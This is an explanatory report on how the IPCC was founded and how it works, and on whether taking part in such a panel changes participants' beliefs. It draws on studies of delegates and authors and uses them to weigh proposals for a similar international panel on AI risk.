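# The IPCC as a precedent for learning between rival camps in scientific risk assessment

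## How the IPCC works and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988. It has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Member governments commission large reviews of the published science, which scientists write without pay. The IPCC's main product is the assessment report. It published the first in 1990, completed the sixth in 2023, and is now preparing the seventh.

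An assessment report has three volumes, each written by a different working group. Working Group I covers physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means ways of cutting emissions. A synthesis report then combines the three. Each volume opens with a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates go through sentence by sentence. In a December 1988 resolution, the UN General Assembly gave the panel the task of assessing the "magnitude, timing and potential environmental and socioeconomic impact" of climate change, along with possible responses (quoted in Keating 2026, *Q&A*). Under the panel's own rules, its reports should be neutral on policy.

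The IPCC interests people well outside climate policy because it brings governments with opposed interests, scientists who disagree and experts from industry into one process that ends in a text every government accepts. Disputes over the risks of AI involve much the same groups, and since 2023 several authors have proposed a similar body for AI. Whether the IPCC is a good precedent depends partly on how it works, and the circumstances of its founding did much to shape that.

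### The founding

In 1985 an international group of scientists met at Villach, Austria, and concluded that the first half of the next century would bring a rise in temperature "greater than any in man's history". They urged scientists and policymakers to start examining policies together. They spoke only for themselves, and most came from developed countries. Mostafa Tolba, the director of UNEP, had just seen governments sign a convention on the ozone layer and wanted to repeat that success, so he wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz to press for action. Agrawala (1997) traces what followed in detail in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*.

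The first result was a small expert committee, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, each named two scientists to it in 1986. The six members had excellent credentials but no budget, and they did not have to report to any government. One close observer compared them to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. Officials who would have to design and carry out climate policy knew little about the group's work.

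Meanwhile Tolba's letter had started an argument in Washington. The Department of Energy refused to treat the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects the department also objected because it was running its own climate assessment, which was competing for the same scientists. The Reagan White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention, but they wanted governments to help settle the contentious science first. An assessment run by governments offered something to each of them, because it would involve officials, give the administration more time and make an eventual treaty more feasible. The United States proposed one, and in mid-1987 WMO's Executive Council asked for "an intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate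 change.

Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably wanted more control over the process, especially over any discussion of what governments should do. It went on to chair the first Working Group III, which then dealt with response strategies. Weart (2013), in *Creating the IPCC*, writes that the Reagan administration preferred a body under the direct control of government representatives because it feared more strong pronouncements from independent scientists, like those at a 1988 conference in Toronto that had called for steep emission cuts. Toronto cannot have prompted the decision, because WMO passed its resolution a year before the conference, as Agrawala points out. It is still plausible that the administration worried about scientists speaking without governments, since Villach had been a meeting of the same kind.

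Another, better reason for putting governments in charge was to win countries' trust. In the mid-1980s Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Skodvin treats this concern for credibility as a main motive for making the process international, and US politics as the reason it became intergovernmental.

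Giving governments such a role was risky. No earlier environmental assessment on this scale had done so, and Weart remarks that the IPCC's constitution looked like "a recipe for paralysis" and may have been meant as one. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues, 2024) explains that the founding resolutions named the IPCC's tasks but not how it should carry them out. Its leaders borrowed WMO's procedures when in doubt and did not have their own rulebook until March 1991. They and their successors have amended it several times since.

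### How a report comes about

The current procedures, which the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Batumi, begin with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate people to attend. Observer organisations are outside bodies, including environmental and industry groups, that the panel admits to its sessions. The Bureau consists of the scientists whom governments elect to lead the work. The meeting drafts an outline, and governments then decide in plenary whether to have the report at all and agree on its scope, chapters, schedule and budget, so they settle which questions it will address before the writing starts. For the seventh assessment, they agreed the outlines in Hangzhou in February 2025 but have yet to agree when the volumes should appear. In early December 2026 they settled the next year's budget but put off the timetable, according to Carbon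 Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them. According to the IPCC, each Bureau member marks first and second preferences, a support unit turns these into a draft list, and the Bureau comments on the list and approves it. The criteria are expertise, a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, geography, gender balance, and a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience. In August 2025 the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees for the seventh assessment. Just over half of those appointed came from developing countries and economies in transition, which is relevant to Bolin's old worry about trust.

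Among the appointees, coordinating lead authors take charge of chapters and lead authors write the sections. Both can enlist contributing authors for particular material. Review editors take no part in the writing and oversee how authors handle comments.

IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. The written rules also require lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments. The duty is stronger in a presentation under the name of Jim Skea, the IPCC's current chair, posted by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. It says that authors must record valid views they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

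Expert review follows and normally lasts eight weeks. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, reviewers nominate themselves and the IPCC admits them on the basis of relevant expertise. Review is therefore the easiest way to take part for someone whom no government would nominate. Authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Far more people review a report than review a journal paper. Agrawala counts between twenty and sixty expert reviewers for each chapter of the 1995 Working Group II report, and some 700 people from 58 countries for the whole report.

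Governments rejoin the process at the second draft, which goes to them and to the experts along with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors then prepare the final chapters. The summary, which is the responsibility of the working group's co-chairs, goes to governments for another round of written comments.

At the end, delegates meet in a plenary session of the working group, where they *approve* the summary for policymakers and *accept* the chapters. In the IPCC's vocabulary, approval means "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement", and authors are present to check that the wording still fits the science. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without going through the lines. By accepting a chapter, they affirm that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, but the lead authors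 remain responsible for its content. The front cover must carry a notice that the report was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

It is easy to lose sight of this. When people say that every government has agreed to an IPCC finding, that is true in the strong sense only of sentences in the summary. For a finding in the chapters, governments have agreed only that the authors did their job properly. (There is a middle grade, *adoption*, for the long text of the synthesis report. Delegates work through it section by section, about a page at a time.)

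The summary and the chapters have to match, and the rules allow either to be changed. Approval signifies that the summary is consistent with the chapters, and the IPCC gives this as its reason for having authors in the room. After the session, the lead authors may also change the chapters where the approved summary requires it, provided they list the changes in writing. Finally, the full panel accepts the whole report, at which point it can note substantial disagreements but cannot alter the summary.

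The IPCC's written rule on agreement is looser than its reputation suggests. Principle 10 of its governing principles asks delegates to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they cannot agree on a matter of procedure, WMO's general regulations apply. If they cannot agree on a report, the differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". In practice, the IPCC follows a stricter consensus rule. It decides without a vote, so a delegation that keeps objecting can block a decision.

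### Why such a process might change minds

In the 1980s, the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of when opponents in a policy dispute are likely to learn from each other. Weible and Nohrstedt summarise it in *The advocacy coalition framework*. An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations that share basic policy beliefs and act together over years. A single coalition can include officials, companies, campaigners, journalists and scientists. Policy disputes typically have one to five coalitions, and their membership is supposed to stay fairly stable for about a decade.

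The framework arranges beliefs in layers. At the top are general values, followed by basic positions on the policy in question. Together these can be called core beliefs, and they rarely change. Below them are secondary beliefs about facts, causes and policy instruments. For example, the view that the state should not tell energy companies what to sell is a core belief, while an estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause is a secondary one. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their core beliefs. They also expected people to filter new information through their existing beliefs and to overestimate both the power and the malice of their opponents, a tendency they called the "devil shift".

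Learning across coalitions means a lasting change in the beliefs of members of one coalition, caused by evidence or argument exchanged with another. A delegate who stops objecting late at night may have learned in this sense, or may have acquiesced, letting the text pass without believing it. Either can lead to an agreed text, so the IPCC's unanimous summaries do not by themselves show whether anyone changed their mind.

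Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed several conditions that favour learning between rival coalitions. The most important here is a forum "prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to participate" and dominated by professional norms, where they suggested such learning is most likely. This can be called a professionalised forum. Prestige draws rivals in because they would lose influence or standing by staying away. Professional norms, which rest on common analytical training, give them some shared way of telling a good argument from a bad one.

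Other conditions concern the dispute itself. Learning should be most likely when conflict is moderate, strong enough that each side has reason to listen to the other but not so strong that both refuse to reconsider. It should also be more likely on problems with accepted data and quantitative theory than on problems without them, and on natural systems than on social ones, because people in a social system can change their behavior strategically in response to what is said about them. Even when neither coalition changes its position, new information may still sway the brokers who try to find a settlement between them. All of these are hypotheses, and Weible and Nohrstedt report that tests of the one about forums have so far given mixed results.

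### How far the IPCC fits the description

The authors' part of the IPCC is a good precedent. Nobody is paid to write a chapter, yet nominees outnumber places by more than five to one. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), which draws on attendance at twelve meetings of lead authors and more than 200 interviews during the sixth assessment, describes authorship as a high-status form of service. One author told the researchers that "my university president now knows who I am". As in other scientific work, authors argue from published literature, answer reviewers and qualify their claims, here using calibrated language, the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for confidence and probability. Working Group I also has the advantage of dealing mostly with physical systems and numerical data, while Working Group III, which deals with energy markets and policies, has much less of this advantage.

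The IPCC's selection criteria do not guarantee that rival coalitions meet in its author teams. They include geography and gender but not membership of an opposing camp. The closest criterion is the requirement for a range of views, which the Bureau has considerable freedom to interpret. O'Reilly and colleagues find that the IPCC deliberately brings together people with different outlooks and lets them reach agreement through discord. But people from different disciplines and regions do not necessarily belong to different coalitions, so a very diverse chapter team could still contain nobody who doubts that the problem is serious.

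The fit is worst in the plenaries that fix the outline and approve the summary, because they consist of state representatives, many of whom answer to ministries with a stake in the wording. Diplomatic norms count for at least as much there as scientific ones. Hughes recounts that Peter Haas, a political scientist known for his work on expert communities, has criticised the panel's intergovernmental character for this reason. O'Reilly and colleagues observed that authors also borrow from diplomacy well before the plenary, for instance by choosing language that would look neutral to governments.

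So the IPCC is best seen as a professionalised forum preceded and followed by negotiation, which makes it harder to use as a test of the hypothesis. If authors from different camps came to agree, the forum might be the cause, but agreement among delegates could also come from bargaining or fatigue.

### The claim for AI

This report tests the claim that a body like the IPCC could move opponents in the AI debate toward shared factual beliefs. The claim covers only secondary beliefs: what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how likely particular harms are, and whether a given safeguard works. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking or who should decide.

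The main early proposals date from 2023, before the international bodies that now assess AI were set up. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that it compared to the IPCC. The commission would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. In October, the technology executives Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. The panel would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and its likely course.

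The IPCC served as a model for other fields before AI. Governments set up a comparable platform for biodiversity in 2012, and researchers have called for one on antimicrobial resistance. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Pearce and Mahony review these attempts and warn that the model does not transfer easily, partly because pursuing consensus can mean leaving out uncertain findings and disagreements.

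AI also looks like a harder case on the framework's own terms. Ho and colleagues expect their commission to struggle with the limited scientific research on advanced AI and with attempts to politicise its work. Many of the disputed quantities, such as how quickly companies will build and release more capable systems, depend on people who will read the assessment and may change their plans in response. Energy companies and governments can also respond to climate assessments, but the physical climate cannot, which is one reason to expect Working Group III to offer a closer comparison than Working Group I.

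The two proposals differ on government involvement, the feature that sets the IPCC apart. Ho and colleagues keep governments involved. Suleyman and Schmidt want their panel "staffed and led by computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats", and they present this as the way the IPCC works. That is a fair description of the people who write the chapters, but diplomats agree the outline before those people start and approve the summary after they finish. A panel without diplomats would avoid the consensus rule, but no government would have endorsed its text, which was the complaint against the Villach report in 1985.

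## Judging whether taking part changed anyone's beliefs

Anyone who claims that the IPCC taught its participants something has to show that their beliefs changed, that the change lasted, and that taking part caused it. Acquiescence and several other things are easy to mistake for learning.

### What can pass for learning

A delegate may drop an objection without changing their mind, perhaps because they won a concession on another paragraph, received instructions from their government, or had a flight to catch. To find out whether the delegate's beliefs changed, a researcher has to ask them privately some months later, when nothing depends on the answer. It also helps to check whether the same person raises the same objection in the next assessment cycle.

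A changed public position is no better as evidence that beliefs have changed. In *When does policy learning lead to policy change?*, Plümer separates changes in beliefs from changes in preferences and in the resulting policy. A government might accept a stricter emissions target because a coalition partner demanded it, while its officials expect as much warming as before. Or an official might accept a higher estimate of warming but keep defending the old position because the minister still holds it.

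In *Policy learning as complex contagion*, Gronow, Brockhaus and colleagues (2021) chose to measure the beliefs of organisations rather than individuals, on the grounds that people who represent an organisation rarely think in ways that contradict it. That is reasonable for a study of policy networks, but it works less well for IPCC delegates, because a researcher would want to find, among other things, any gap between what a delegate thinks and what the ministry says.

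Participants can also learn something without changing their conclusions. They may now understand how climate models work, or why the other side worries about energy prices, and still give the same estimate as before. Learning can even strengthen existing views. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a review which found that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce what its members already believe. A questionnaire therefore has to ask for the estimate itself, because participants can truthfully answer yes to "did you learn anything?" whether or not their estimate changed.

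Turnover can also shift a group's average belief without anyone changing their mind. This happens if a ministry replaces a sceptical delegate with a convinced one, or if frustrated participants drop out and contented ones stay. The IPCC is especially exposed to this problem because it deliberately mixes new authors with experienced ones, so a comparison of one cycle's authors with the next cycle's provides little evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. A researcher has to follow the same individuals, including those who leave.

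Finally, participants' beliefs might have changed even if they had not taken part. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, followed Swiss climate policy through surveys in 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22. The Paris Agreement, the school strikes and a referendum in which voters rejected a new climate law all came between the last two surveys. A change in beliefs over that period could have many causes, and the only real remedy is to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

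### The IPCC's own learning

The literature also uses the word "learning" for changes in the IPCC as an organisation. In *Learning*, Beck and Siebenhüner distinguish adaptive learning, in which an organisation changes its procedures but not its aims, from reflexive learning, in which it rethinks its aims and basic assumptions, such as who counts as an expert. By their account, the panel has substantially revised its procedures at least three times, in 1993, 1999 and 2010, and has nearly always done so adaptively.

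Their main exception followed a dispute in 1995 over chapter 8 of the Working Group I report. Some US scientists alleged that its authors had evaded the review rules, and the panel later made those rules much more formal. In 2010 the IPCC faced a second crisis, after critics found errors in its fourth assessment, including a statement that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. The InterAcademy Council, an alliance of national science academies, called for fundamental changes, but the IPCC made smaller ones. Beck and Siebenhüner think its consensus procedures helped narrow the options to what every government could accept. Bremer and Wagner, in *A Model at Its Limits*, trace how the panel tried to improve its way of working and where those efforts stalled.

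This history is useful for anyone designing such a body, but it covers only the IPCC's procedures. Those procedures and the delegates' estimates of future warming could each change without the other.

### A measure of the weight people put on evidence

For beliefs that people can state as a number, a simple measure makes the comparison with outsiders concrete. It takes a person's estimate before and after the process and divides the change by the distance between the first estimate and the figure the evidence supports:

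weight on evidence = (belief after − belief before) / (evidence − belief before)

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the figure in the evidence, and the weight is the share given to the evidence. A weight of 0 means the person's belief did not change, a weight of 1 means they adopted the evidence's figure, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

In an invented example, a delegate thinks there is a 20% chance that warming will pass a certain level by a certain date, while the evidence supports 60%. After taking part in the IPCC, the delegate says 30%, a move of 10 points out of a possible 40, or a weight of 0.25. A similar official also starts at 20% but only reads the published summary, and moves to 26%, which is 6 points out of 40, or a weight of 0.15. The difference of 0.10 estimates the effect of taking part beyond that of reading the summary. Here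 it equals four percentage points, so most of the delegate's ten-point move would probably have happened without the meetings.

The estimate could still be wrong for several reasons, the most serious of which is selection. The ministry may have sent the delegate because they were already more open-minded than their colleague, in which case they would have changed their beliefs more from reading alone. Matching people on profession, government and starting belief helps, but none of these measures openness. The estimate of the IPCC's effect could instead be too low if the delegate comes home and talks to the colleague, because that changes the colleague's beliefs too.

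Participants also help write the summary that readers treat as the evidence. Suppose delegates negotiated the figure down from 60% to 50%, and a researcher used the published number. The same delegate, still at 30%, would have a weight of 0.33, and the gap with the reader would grow from 0.10 to 0.13. The process would appear more persuasive only because its participants had changed the figure used to measure persuasion. It is safer to choose the figure beforehand, from a source outside the process.

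Even a clear difference of 0.10 between the delegate and the reader would not establish cross-coalition learning, which requires evidence or argument from the other camp. The difference might arise only because the delegate spent a week with the material and the reader spent an hour. To separate these explanations, a study would need a third group that gets the same week of briefings from scientists but never meets its opponents.

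The measure is unreliable when someone starts close to the evidence. A person who says 58% and later 57% gets a weight of −0.5, which is probably noise. The measure therefore needs many people and a reasonable initial distance between their views and the evidence. A low weight can be justified, since someone with good information of their own should keep part of their old view. A person who gives full weight to a mistaken summary has moved a long way in the wrong direction.

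### What studies of other forums found

In the most direct attempt to measure learning in a mixed forum, Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014, *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*) surveyed 121 participants in ten US marine aquaculture partnerships. In these standing groups, officials, growers, academics and sometimes environmental critics advise on fish and shellfish farming. Between 56% and 87% of those surveyed reported learning, depending on the kind of learning.

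*Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem* (Vince 2010) used earlier data from the same project, with 129 responses from nine partnerships and a response rate of 68%. The survey asked people whether they had changed their professional opinion on any scientific or technical issue "at least partially" through the partnership, and asked a similar question about policy issues. Of the 110 people who answered, 61 (55%) said yes to at least one question. The wording makes this result less encouraging, since even one change of opinion partly due to the partnership counted. The share who said yes ranged from 30% in a Florida group to 78% in a Maryland one, but each of those figures is based on about a dozen people or fewer.

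The survey was done only once, with no comparison group, and a single changed opinion on a minor technical point was enough for a yes. Vince points out that the partnership may have been only a secondary cause. The answers also don't show whether people moved towards the evidence. They do show that many participants in a contentious field were willing to say they had changed their minds, which is more than the advocacy coalition framework might suggest, since it depicts opponents as stubborn.

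Including environmental critics in a partnership seems to have taught people something without clearly changing what they concluded. Vince scored how much people thought the partnership had improved their understanding of aquaculture science, law, economics and other people's perspectives. Adjusted for other factors, the score was higher in partnerships that included critics. But 57% of people in those partnerships said their opinion had changed, against 53% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both higher scores and changed opinions were linked to fair and civil facilitation and to a sense that everyone needed a deal because failure would delay progress for years.

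Leach and colleagues found that people who had acquired new knowledge were more likely to change their opinions. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that people gained more knowledge where the science was uncertain. The framework predicts more learning across coalitions where data and theory are well accepted, so this result is mildly encouraging for a field as unsettled as AI. But the most likely explanation is simply that people had more left to learn. A later analysis of the ten partnerships, *Diversity, Trust, and Social Learning in Collaborative Governance*, found that a mix of beliefs helped learning more where trust was high.

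A stronger design surveys the same participants more than once. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila do this for Finnish climate policy in *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*. In two waves, organisations reported their policy beliefs, their sources of scientific information and whom they worked with. The researchers test whether the beliefs of pairs of organisations moved closer together. They analyse pairs within a coalition separately from pairs that cross coalitions, which earlier studies tended to combine. Their main explanatory factor is the reputation of whoever supplied the scientific information, so the study comes close to directly testing whether prestige helps an argument spread between camps. Their conference abstract gives the design but no results.

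An earlier two-wave study by Gronow and colleagues examined forest conservation policy in Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam. An organisation's network contacts helped to explain how its beliefs changed in Indonesia and Vietnam, where relations were collaborative, but not in Brazil, where there was more conflict. The theory behind the study is that people give up value-laden beliefs only when a large enough share of their contacts influence them in the same direction. If that is right, a week among scientists may do little to change the beliefs of a delegate who then returns to a ministry full of people who think otherwise.

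The usual objection to network studies is that like-minded people seek each other out, so similar beliefs may be the reason for the contact. With three rounds of Swiss data, Kammerer and Ingold could test whether contact also made beliefs more similar, and found that contact and similarity reinforced each other. Organisations that worked together even grew more alike in their basic policy positions, which should be very stable according to the framework. But the study measured beliefs partly from responses to government consultations, which are public positions, and two organisations can converge without either getting closer to the truth.

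The most discouraging finding comes from Ireland. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila's *Can policy forums overcome echo chamber effects by enabling policy learning?* surveyed 52 of the 57 main organisations in Irish climate policy in late 2013. The organisations tended to take advice from those that already agreed with them, and tended not to take it from those they met at policy forums. The survey is a weak test of the hypothesis about professionalised forums, because it counted any meeting for exchanging ideas as a forum, including think-tank events. Fewer than half of the organisations had attended one. It does show that meeting at forums is not enough to make opponents take each other's advice.

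### What exists for the IPCC

Nobody appears to have published a survey that recorded IPCC participants' beliefs both before and after they served. The existing surveys recorded beliefs at only one point in time. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, by Wynes, Davis and colleagues, reports how likely 211 IPCC authors thought various climate outcomes were. About 86% expected more than 2°C of warming by 2100, according to Coast Reporter's *New survey of IPCC authors reveals doubt and hope*. Authors who worked on solutions were barely more optimistic than those who worked on impacts. The researchers took this as a sign that the two groups were not isolated from each other, but it could equally mean that they had read the same papers before they were appointed.

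In 2021 the journal *Nature* put similar questions to the 233 Working Group I authors, and 92 replied, according to YouGov's *Most climate scientists expect catastrophe*. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) covers working methods, such as the clumsy spreadsheets that authors used for review comments. None of these surveys measured authors' beliefs before they took part.

The remaining evidence is less direct. Experiments deserve the most trust, because random assignment deals with both selection and outside events. No one has randomly assigned people to take part in the IPCC, and the experiment researchers ran with climate negotiators tested how they responded to forecasts, not how taking part affected them. The nearest practical substitute would be to compare appointed authors with the nominees the IPCC turns down, more than 3,000 of them for the seventh assessment. The two groups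 are similar in many ways, although the Bureau presumably picked the stronger candidates. Surveying both groups before and after the assessment would come close to the comparison in the invented example.

People write private documents at a known date and usually without an outside audience in mind, so these documents can show what someone believed while saying something else in public, as the oil industry's internal papers do. They are less useful for showing why a belief changed, and the ones researchers obtain are rarely representative.

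In an interview, a researcher can at least ask what changed someone's mind and press for details. But memories change, and people who gave years of unpaid work to the IPCC have reason to describe its participants as open-minded. An interview is much stronger evidence if the person can point to something they wrote at the time.

Session records rank lower as evidence of changed beliefs, although they are the best source on how the text changed. They show who objected and when the objection stopped, but not whether the objector was persuaded or just gave in. The IPCC's published review comments have the same weakness, because a reviewer who makes a point on the first draft and drops it on the second may have accepted the authors' reply or given up.

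Public statements are the weakest evidence that someone's beliefs changed, because people make them for many other reasons. They are stronger evidence when making them harms the speaker. If a participant tells their own side that the other side was right about a fact, and keeps saying so after losing friends or funding over it, they are unlikely to have agreed without being persuaded.

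## Giving governments a seat: what delegates learned

Governments got a seat in the IPCC partly because Bolin and others thought governments would trust findings their own officials had helped assess. Researchers have since studied those officials by sitting in on approval sessions and interviewing participants. One team also ran an experiment, which is more rigorous but took place outside the IPCC.

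### The Paris experiment

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues describe interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They say more than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, but their summary table lists only 104 negotiators. They call the rest non-negotiator policymakers, a label that may be loose because the questionnaire also offered roles such as researcher and journalist.

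The interviewers first asked how much warming to expect by 2100 if every country carried out the pledges it had made for Paris. Respondents gave a probability for each of four ranges: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. They then saw one possible path for emissions after 2030, along with the warming that 30 climate models from the IPCC's fifth assessment projected for it. The interviewers asked for the four probabilities again, based on those forecasts.

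Each respondent saw one of three charts, chosen at random. All three had a line at the mean and a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts. The first had nothing else, which is how Working Group I had presented such results. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

About 19% of the policymakers reported the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved toward it, and 18% changed none of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the square root of the summed squared differences. The average distance from the forecast fell from 0.41 for the first answers to 0.32 for the second, so the policymakers closed only about a fifth of the gap. Their second answers were on average 0.21 from their first, but much of that movement did not bring them closer to the forecast.

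This is a weight of roughly 0.2 on the evidence, on the measure introduced earlier. The match is loose because the interviewers' first question left emissions after 2030 open and the second fixed them, so part of any change could reflect the new question. That makes the small change in answers more surprising. Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of the models should have reported the forecast. A well-informed respondent might still have suspected that the spread of 30 models understates the real uncertainty.

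The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with MBA students playing delegates in a simulated negotiation in Rotterdam in 2016. The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods section. The students started with expectations similar to the policymakers' but ended closer to the forecast, and a quarter of them reported it almost exactly. They were also about 17 years younger on average and did not answer to a government, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of being a policymaker. Within the Paris group, negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers, but only by about 0.04 on the distance scale, and the difference was clearer on some measures than on others.

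Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations for the policymakers' caution but cannot choose between them. The first is that policymakers were more confident in their initial answers than students were, and confident people tend to take less advice. This fits the policymakers who were not negotiators, among whom the more confident stayed further from the forecast, but not the negotiators, whose distance from the forecast was unrelated to their confidence. Second, the negotiators may have hesitated, knowingly or not, to give a figure at odds with their country's position, in which case the experiment partly measured diplomatic caution. Third, people may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, reporting how much warming they expected overall, allowing for their doubts about whether emissions would follow the path on the chart.

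Policymakers whose chart showed every model's estimate were more likely to move toward the forecast than those whose chart showed only the box, except in the range above 4°C. They did not find their chart more credible. Perhaps it helped because they could count the dots in each range, while those who saw only the box had to guess how the forecasts were spread inside it. The benefit appears when the researchers check, range by range, whether an answer moved closer to the forecast. It is not statistically significant on other measures, such as overall distance, and the students showed no benefit. Someone should repeat the test before the IPCC redesigns its figures around it.

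In the first answers, the median policymaker gave an 8% chance of staying below 2°C, at the same conference where governments agreed to keep warming well below that level. The two are consistent because the question assumed the pledges made so far, while the agreement expected countries to strengthen them. But anyone who inferred the delegates' expectations from the text they adopted would have been badly wrong.

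The experiment tested how people read forecasts in IPCC formats, not what happens when delegates spend days questioning the scientists who wrote the text. Nobody interviewed the policymakers again to see whether the change lasted. Any study of the sessions themselves would need a baseline for what negotiators take from reading alone, and this result is best used as that baseline.

### What delegates pick up in the sessions

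When delegates cannot agree on a sentence in plenary, the chair sends those concerned to a smaller meeting with the authors, either a scheduled contact group or an improvised "huddle". *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes delegates using these meetings to ask what scientific terms mean, while authors look for plainer language. Much of the plenary discussion is also about clarifying terms. So delegates seem to gain technical understanding, at least of the passages that concern them. But many also negotiate in the UN climate talks and want to know how a concept might help or hurt them there, so understanding a finding better can also help them resist it.

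Some delegates have decades to learn. David Warrilow attended IPCC sessions for the United Kingdom from 1995 until 2016, and Bureau members regarded him as someone who knew both the science and the politics. Governments sometimes give such delegates looser instructions, which leaves them more room to act on what they know. Hughes does not say how much of this Warrilow learned at the IPCC, and a government that takes the panel seriously is likely to send someone who is already an expert.

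Most delegates have less freedom. *Diplomacy in Action*, by Kouw and Petersen, draws on their experience in the Dutch delegation. Petersen attended seven plenaries as a member between 2001 and 2014. Specialists in the Netherlands flagged problems in each draft, and officials prepared instructions for each session. Even when a report author persuades a delegate, the delegate's instructions may still require an objection.

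A dispute in Stockholm in 2013 shows that delegates can follow the science well without anyone revising an estimate. It concerned climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Since the previous report, the authors had lowered the bottom of the likely range from 2°C to 1.5°C and left the top at 4.5°C. They wanted to delete a sentence about the lower figure because the two reports had used different methods. Some countries insisted on keeping it because it suggested that climate change might be milder than expected. Others objected to mentioning the bottom of the range without the top.

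Petersen asked the authors to confirm that both ranges were expert judgements with a similar likelihood. They reluctantly did, which removed their reason for avoiding the comparison, and within five minutes the group accepted a sentence that gave both facts. The delegates had to understand what the range meant and where it came from, but they could accept the sentence whatever they thought the true value was.

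Mutual understanding was harder to reach in Copenhagen a year later. The authors had drawn a map of impacts that scientists could attribute to climate change. Several African and Latin American delegations objected that the map had large gaps where little research had been done, and that policymakers would take the gaps to mean that no harm had occurred. The authors kept repeating their standards for attribution. Both sides eventually accepted a figure that grouped impacts by continent and showed how many studies lay behind them. Kouw and Petersen write that the delegates who opposed the map showed little understanding of what its authors had intended. They also describe authors who arrive with naive ideas about politics and gradually realise that they are practising it, so scientists also learn from governments.

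*Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) describes how assessments create or change personal relationships, which can then affect how ideas spread. This is plausible, but the evidence is the perceptions of people involved in a UNEP assessment and in Working Group III's part of the IPCC's fifth assessment.

Observers have trouble going further because the sessions mix scientific and political work, as Shaw and others who gained access to them found. De Pryck, who attended plenaries between 2014 and 2022, explains in *Governmental Approval* that delegates settle a text when nobody asks for the floor any more, whatever the reason for the silence. De Pryck also argues, in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, that the panel's work is less about educating or convincing people than is generally expected.

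### Who comes prepared

A delegation can learn only from discussions it attends and can follow. Since 1990, an average of 111 governments have attended the sessions that approve synthesis reports, with about 2.5 delegates each. But according to Hughes, 104 of the 177 countries that attended at least one of these sessions were represented by a single person, who could not attend two contact groups at once. These groups also work in English outside the interpreters' working hours.

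Preparation at home varies at least as much. A delegation that wants to change a sentence needs an argument from the underlying report, which runs to more than 1,000 pages per working group. Well-resourced governments ask experts in several ministries to read it. Of the 19 developing countries and economies in transition that replied to an IPCC survey, six had not reviewed any part of the third or fourth assessment. Hughes thinks the real share is probably much higher. The final draft of the summary often reaches delegates only a day or even an hour before the session opens, so those who have not studied the earlier drafts have little time to catch up.

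Attendance drops further during long sessions. Quartz reported that when the session on the sixth assessment's synthesis report overran, no delegates from Africa or South America and few from other developing countries remained at the end.

About 30 governments do most of the talking. In the sixth assessment's working group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made 59% of recorded interventions. Money is only part of the reason. Japan has sent about 15 delegates on average but spoke far less than India, whose delegations have averaged fewer than three. Small states have also found ways around a lack of money. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to approve the sixth synthesis report, three of them registered from Climate Analytics, a research institute.

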